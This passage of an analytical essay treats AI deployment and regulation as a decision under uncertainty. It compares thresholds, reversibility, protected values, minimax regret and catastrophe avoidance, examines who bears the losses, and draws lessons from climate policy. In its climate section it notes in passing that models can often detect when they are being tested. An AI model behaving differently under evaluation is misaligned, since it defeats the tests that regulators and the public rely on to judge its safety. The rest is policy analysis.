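| 8 | 10% | 10% | 9.9% |

The case for restraint is strongest when the truth takes about four years to emerge. By then a release is nearly impossible to undo, while half the loss from restraint can still be recovered. If the truth takes eight years, restraint loses that advantage. The pattern would reverse if researchers left faster than users became dependent, so regulators need to know how fast each choice becomes irreversible.

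The table assumes that people learn the truth at the same speed under either choice. If they could learn only from use, as Gans's model allows, nobody would discover that a rule was a mistake, so being able to repeal it easily would not help. In the row of the first table where rules are easy to undo and releases are hard to undo, the loss from mistaken restraint would then rise from 20 to 110, and the threshold would rise from 2.2% to 10.8%. Anyone who defends restraint because governments can lift it therefore has to explain what evidence would persuade governments to do so.

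Kaivanto adds the value of better future evidence to the loss from wrongly allowing a harmful product, since allowing it gives up the chance to decide later. Some of that value may also belong in the loss from wrongly restricting AI, because restraint can give up the chance to learn.

### Losses without a common scale

The formula works only if every loss is in the same units, but the losses include deaths, jobs, political freedom and years of scientific progress. Kaivanto distinguishes ordinary values from "protected values", which people refuse to trade for anything. Someone who regards all species as sacred, for instance, would accept no finite sum for the extinction of one. A protected value makes one of the losses in the formula infinite, so the threshold becomes 0% or 100% and evidence about *p* no longer matters. Strict versions of the precautionary principle have this effect, and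 Kaivanto thinks some industry-backed versions of an opposing "innovation principle" do too. If someone holds a protected value on each side, such as human survival and freedom from a world government, the threshold is undefined.

Officials can still avoid putting a price on a life. Rearranged, the formula justifies restraint when *C_D* is more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times *C_R*. At a 5% chance of danger, a mistaken release would have to be more than 19 times as bad as mistaken restraint. At 1% the multiple is 99, and at 0.1% it is 999. A legislator can debate whether a wave of hospital cyberattacks is 19 times as bad as a two-year delay in better diagnostic software without stating either loss in dollars. Sunstein observes that refusing to assign a value doesn't avoid the trade-off, because any decision implies a value.

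Gibson and Tang suggest that AI regulators borrow a practice from environmental policy and develop a standard measure of risk. That would help most with recurring harms, such as fraud or medical errors, and less with extinction, where people disagree about how much to count.

That disagreement can matter more than reversibility. With both mistakes hard to undo, raising *H* from 1,000 to 100,000 lowers the threshold from 9.9% to 0.11%. The 97% limit in Bostrom's simplest model is based only on people now alive, whereas someone who also counts future generations can justify very long delays for small reductions in the risk of extinction. Measuring how quickly laws change or users switch models won't settle this disagreement.

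### Three decision rules on the same figures

The methods so far minimise expected cost, which requires an estimate of *p*. When regulators can't estimate *p*, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty, they sometimes use rules that don't depend on it.

Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible regret is smaller. In this example a correct decision causes no loss, so the largest regret is *C_D* from releasing and *C_R* from restraining. Catastrophe avoidance needs a threshold above which a loss counts as a catastrophe, assumed here to be 500. The government restrains if a release could cause a loss above 500 and restraint could not. Otherwise it chooses the option with the lower expected cost. The table assumes a 5% chance of danger.

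| Situation | Lowest expected cost | Minimax regret | Catastrophe avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules easy to undo, releases hard | Restrain | Restrain | Restrain |
| Rules hard to undo, releases easy | Release | Restrain | Release |
| Both hard to undo | Release | Restrain | Restrain |
| Both easy to undo | Release | Restrain | Release |

Minimax regret favors restraint in all four cases, even where the costs are 110 and 100. It gives the same answers as an expected-cost calculation that assumes a 50% chance of danger. That is a strong assumption, and the rule is meant for people who don't want to assume a probability. If the true chance were 0.1% and both mistakes were hard to undo, a government following the rule would accept an expected cost of about 100 to avoid one of less than 1.

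The rule is more reasonable if the government can release a system to only some people. Suppose each loss grows in proportion to the share of people affected. Releasing to 9.9% of users then limits the largest regret to 90, compared with 100 for complete restraint and 910 for full release. This supports the kind of limited release Anthropic chose for Claude Mythos, but developers can't limit release this way once they publish a model's weights.

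Under catastrophe avoidance, the same improvement in recall can change the government's decision or have no effect on it, depending on where someone drew the line for a catastrophe. If better recall raised the recoverable share of the harm to 50%, a mistaken release would cause a loss of 510, which is still above the line, and the government would still restrain. At 52%, the loss would be 490, which is below the line, and the government would release.

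Catastrophe avoidance is a qualified form of maximin, which compares only the worst outcomes. An article in Lawfare applies maximin to AI and notes that governments already regulate climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without being able to quantify the risks fully. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being, but finds it attractive in four cases. In the first two, the worst outcome is either terrible and fairly likely, or so terrible that it is worth avoiding even though it is unlikely, and an expected-cost calculation would lead to the same choice. In the third, very bad outcomes are likelier than moderately bad ones, and in the fourth, nobody can assign probabilities at all.

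Many people would place AI catastrophe under the last condition, but Sunstein warns that maximin becomes hard to defend there if eliminating the danger also means losing very large gains, and Bostrom thinks a long delay would lose them. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) calls his closing paragraphs a "(mildly desperate) request for help" from decision theorists. A government that adopts one of these rules is therefore making a contestable choice, and it should show what it would have done under each of the others.

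### Who holds the option and who bears the loss

A single decision-maker who bears every cost exists only in the formula.

| Option | Who can use it | Who loses if they use it badly |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a hosted model | The developer, or a government that can give it orders | Users who depend on the model, or outsiders it harms in the meantime |
| Withhold weights | The developer, until it publishes them | Victims of misuse anywhere, or researchers and small firms that needed the model |
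| Repeal a rule | The legislature or agency that made it | Firms the rule keeps out, and patients and customers they would have served |
| Resume work after a pause | Developers and their governments | Workers and investors if the pause lasts too long, and potentially everyone if it ends too soon |
| Act on test results | Officials who receive them | The public, which may never see the results |

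Because a developer bears only part of the harm, it will set the threshold too high. Suppose it would lose the whole 100 from mistaken restraint but suffer only a tenth of the 910 from a mistaken release. It would then hold its product back only if the chance of danger exceeded 52%, although the right threshold for society is 9.9%. An official may err in the other direction. If voters blame her for every disaster but for only a tenth of the benefits she prevents, she will restrain anything with a chance of danger above 1.1%.

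*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds the same conflict at a larger scale. It suggests that, under its assumptions, humanity as a whole might rationally accept a risk of a few percent, while people who care mainly about their own survival should accept more. Safer techniques might then lead such people to deploy sooner, which would cancel some of the benefit.

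Bostrom argues that, other things equal, people who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier launch. If successful AI medicine added 20 years to everyone's life, someone with five years left would gain life expectancy from a launch as long as the risk of extinction was below 80%. For someone with 60 years left, the limit would be 25%. Neither of them decides when to launch, and people not yet born, who would lose the most from extinction, have no say.

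These differences affect which safeguards make sense, but not the total loss. Liability can make a developer take more of the harm into account, up to the point where it goes bankrupt. Publishing test results lets people who bear the risk judge those who hold the option. An official who has to publish estimates of both losses will find it harder to count only one.

### What carries over from climate policy

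Comparing how long each mistake lasts makes sense for AI too, and so does Bretteville and Aaheim's rule that a permanent loss matters to the decision only if people might later want to reverse it.

Delay matters sooner in AI than in climate policy. Sunstein reports that Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer once described the net loss from delaying emission cuts by ten years as "trivially small". With AI, a delay of a few months can be long enough for open models to catch up with closed ones.

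Restraint by one country also works differently in AI than in climate policy. A country that cuts its emissions by a million tonnes keeps roughly that much gas out of the air whatever its neighbours do, though some of its industry may move abroad. But a country that withholds an AI model may prevent almost none of the harm if a rival publishes an equally capable one the next week. Climate models with a single planner leave this out, and *q* can matter more than any of the other figures.

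Scientists can study the climate from public measurements, and measuring the atmosphere doesn't change it. Much of the evidence about AI belongs to companies with a reason to withhold it, and models can often detect when they are being tested. Climate scientists could give a range for the warming they expected, such as the 1.8 to 4.0°C by 2100 that Sunstein cites, even though the resulting damage was much less certain. Nobody has a comparable range for AI catastrophe based on measurements of the process that would cause it.

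A power company can replace coal with another source of electricity, but a government that forbids the most capable AI may have no substitute for the medicines that AI could have helped discover. Sunstein's point that later generations will be richer also applies less well to AI, because restricting it might leave them poorer than they would otherwise be.

The climate economists mostly took the degree of irreversibility as given, so the planner could choose only how much to cut emissions and when. With AI, governments and developers can change both recoverable shares before they decide anything else, by keeping a model on the developer's servers, rehearsing its withdrawal, or writing an end date into a rule. In the invented example, at a 10% chance of danger and with both mistakes hard to undo, improving either share removes about 40% of the expected loss. A planner who could only restrain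 or release could not achieve that reduction.
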